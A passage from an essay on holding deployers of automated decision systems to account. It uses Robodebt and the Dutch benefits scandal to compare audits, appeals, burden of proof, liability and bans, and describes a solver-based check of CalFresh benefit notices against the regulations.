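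The legal advice stayed hidden. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later established that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding precedent, but the department did not appeal against those rulings and kept using the method on everyone else.

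A court case finally stopped it. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped Deanna Amato challenge her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and conceded that hers was invalid. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

A more detailed letter to Amato would not have done this. The most useful sentence it could have included was "our lawyers doubt that we may do this", but a right to an explanation of an algorithm's output would not have required the department to include it.

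### What else can hold a deployer to account?

Other mechanisms rely on different information, and some need no explanation of individual outputs.

| Mechanism | Information it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | Results for many people, the groups they belong to, and a reliable way to tell which decisions were right | Nobody has to act on the findings, or the deployer chooses the data |
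| Appeal to someone who can reverse the decision | The person's file, the rule applied and the reason for the result | Few people appeal, and a successful appeal may change only one case |
| Burden of proof on the deployer | Evidence for each decision, which the deployer has to keep | Many people never contest a decision, so the deployer never has to prove it |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, how, and what it cost | Cases take years, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit |
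| Ban on the use | What the organisation uses the system for | A narrow definition is easy to avoid, and a broad one also removes useful systems |

An outcome audit could have exposed both scandals cheaply. An auditor could have taken 200 Robodebt demands, obtained payslips from employers, and counted how many debts were real. In the Netherlands, an auditor could have compared how often the model flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But an audit needs consequences, and New York City's Local Law 144 largely lacks them because it sets no pass mark. Vredenburgh points to a better arrangement in American discrimination law, where a troubling statistical pattern can oblige an employer to justify its hiring practice, so the affected person doesn't have to work out the fault alone.

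Appeals depend most on explanations, because the person appealing has to say what was wrong with the decision. The Dutch and Australian governments both had appeal systems, and both failed. Dutch judges shared the tax authority's harsh reading of the law, while Australian tribunal members saw the fault but could correct only the case in front of them. Appeals would work better if reviewers published their rulings and an agency that lost repeatedly on the same point had to suspend the practice or take the point to a higher court.

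Putting the burden of proof on the department would probably have done the most to prevent Robodebt. An annual income can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the department could not have established most of these debts without further evidence. The law already required it to establish them, but in practice it sent demands and left people to disprove them. The burden therefore has to apply before an organisation collects money or stops a payment, not only after someone complains. This would have helped Dutch parents less, because the law as the courts then read it demanded full repayment even when the authority could prove only a small shortfall.

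When a private company refuses an application, the law must also specify what the company has to prove. David's lender could easily prove that its software counted only half of his income, so the law would have to make it also prove that this rule was permissible.

Liability can make a deployer pay for the harm. Robodebt's victims won A$112 million in a class action settled in 2020, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The deterrent is weaker than these sums suggest, because taxpayers bore the cost, years after the officials had made their decisions. Claimants must also identify the responsible party. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, notes that public systems often combine work by several agencies and companies, and that explaining one refusal may reveal nothing about the supplier or its data. A claimant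 would need contracts and design records to find out who made the relevant choice.

Bans need the least information about a model, but deciding what to ban is hard. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, would allow full automation only with interpretable models, and would not automate predictions that depend on human choices, such as whether a borrower will repay. Robodebt would have passed both tests, because dividing by 26 is about as interpretable as a calculation can be and the scheme did not predict anyone's behaviour. The EU's AI Act might not have covered it either, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European in Mia's position would probably have had to use the GDPR.

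*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests a more promising limit, advising against uses in which AI largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs. If this advice were extended to all software, it would have covered Robodebt, which left most of the checking to the people accused of owing money.

### Checking an explanation against the law

Researchers have also tried to test automatically whether the reason in a notice can legally support the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a system for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. It works in three steps:

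1. A language model translates the programme's regulations into logical rules, such as "if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible". Each rule keeps a reference to its source.
2. The model translates the agency's notice into the same form, and the system adds the facts of the case.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it lists the legal provisions involved.

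In one case, a county ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He received $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction between the county's reason, its decision and the regulations.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the system on 50 cases reconstructed from appeal decisions. To create faulty notices, they kept each explanation but reversed the outcome, so that a notice might cite excessive income as the reason for granting benefits. The solver gave the expected verdict about 98% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the provision at fault, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income rules to 0.83 for citizenship rules, where 1 is perfect.

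Reversing the outcome produces a contradiction that any caseworker would notice. Real unlawful notices are usually subtler, as David's was, and the test included none of them. The system also can't decide questions that require judgment, such as whether someone had a good reason for missing a deadline. A notice can also pass even if its facts are false, because the solver checks only whether the statements are consistent.

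Even so, an agency could run this check on every notice before sending it, which would protect people who would never appeal. Someone independent would need to write the legal rules. If Robodebt's designers had written them, they could have defined fortnightly income as annual income divided by 26, and Mia's debt would have passed the check.
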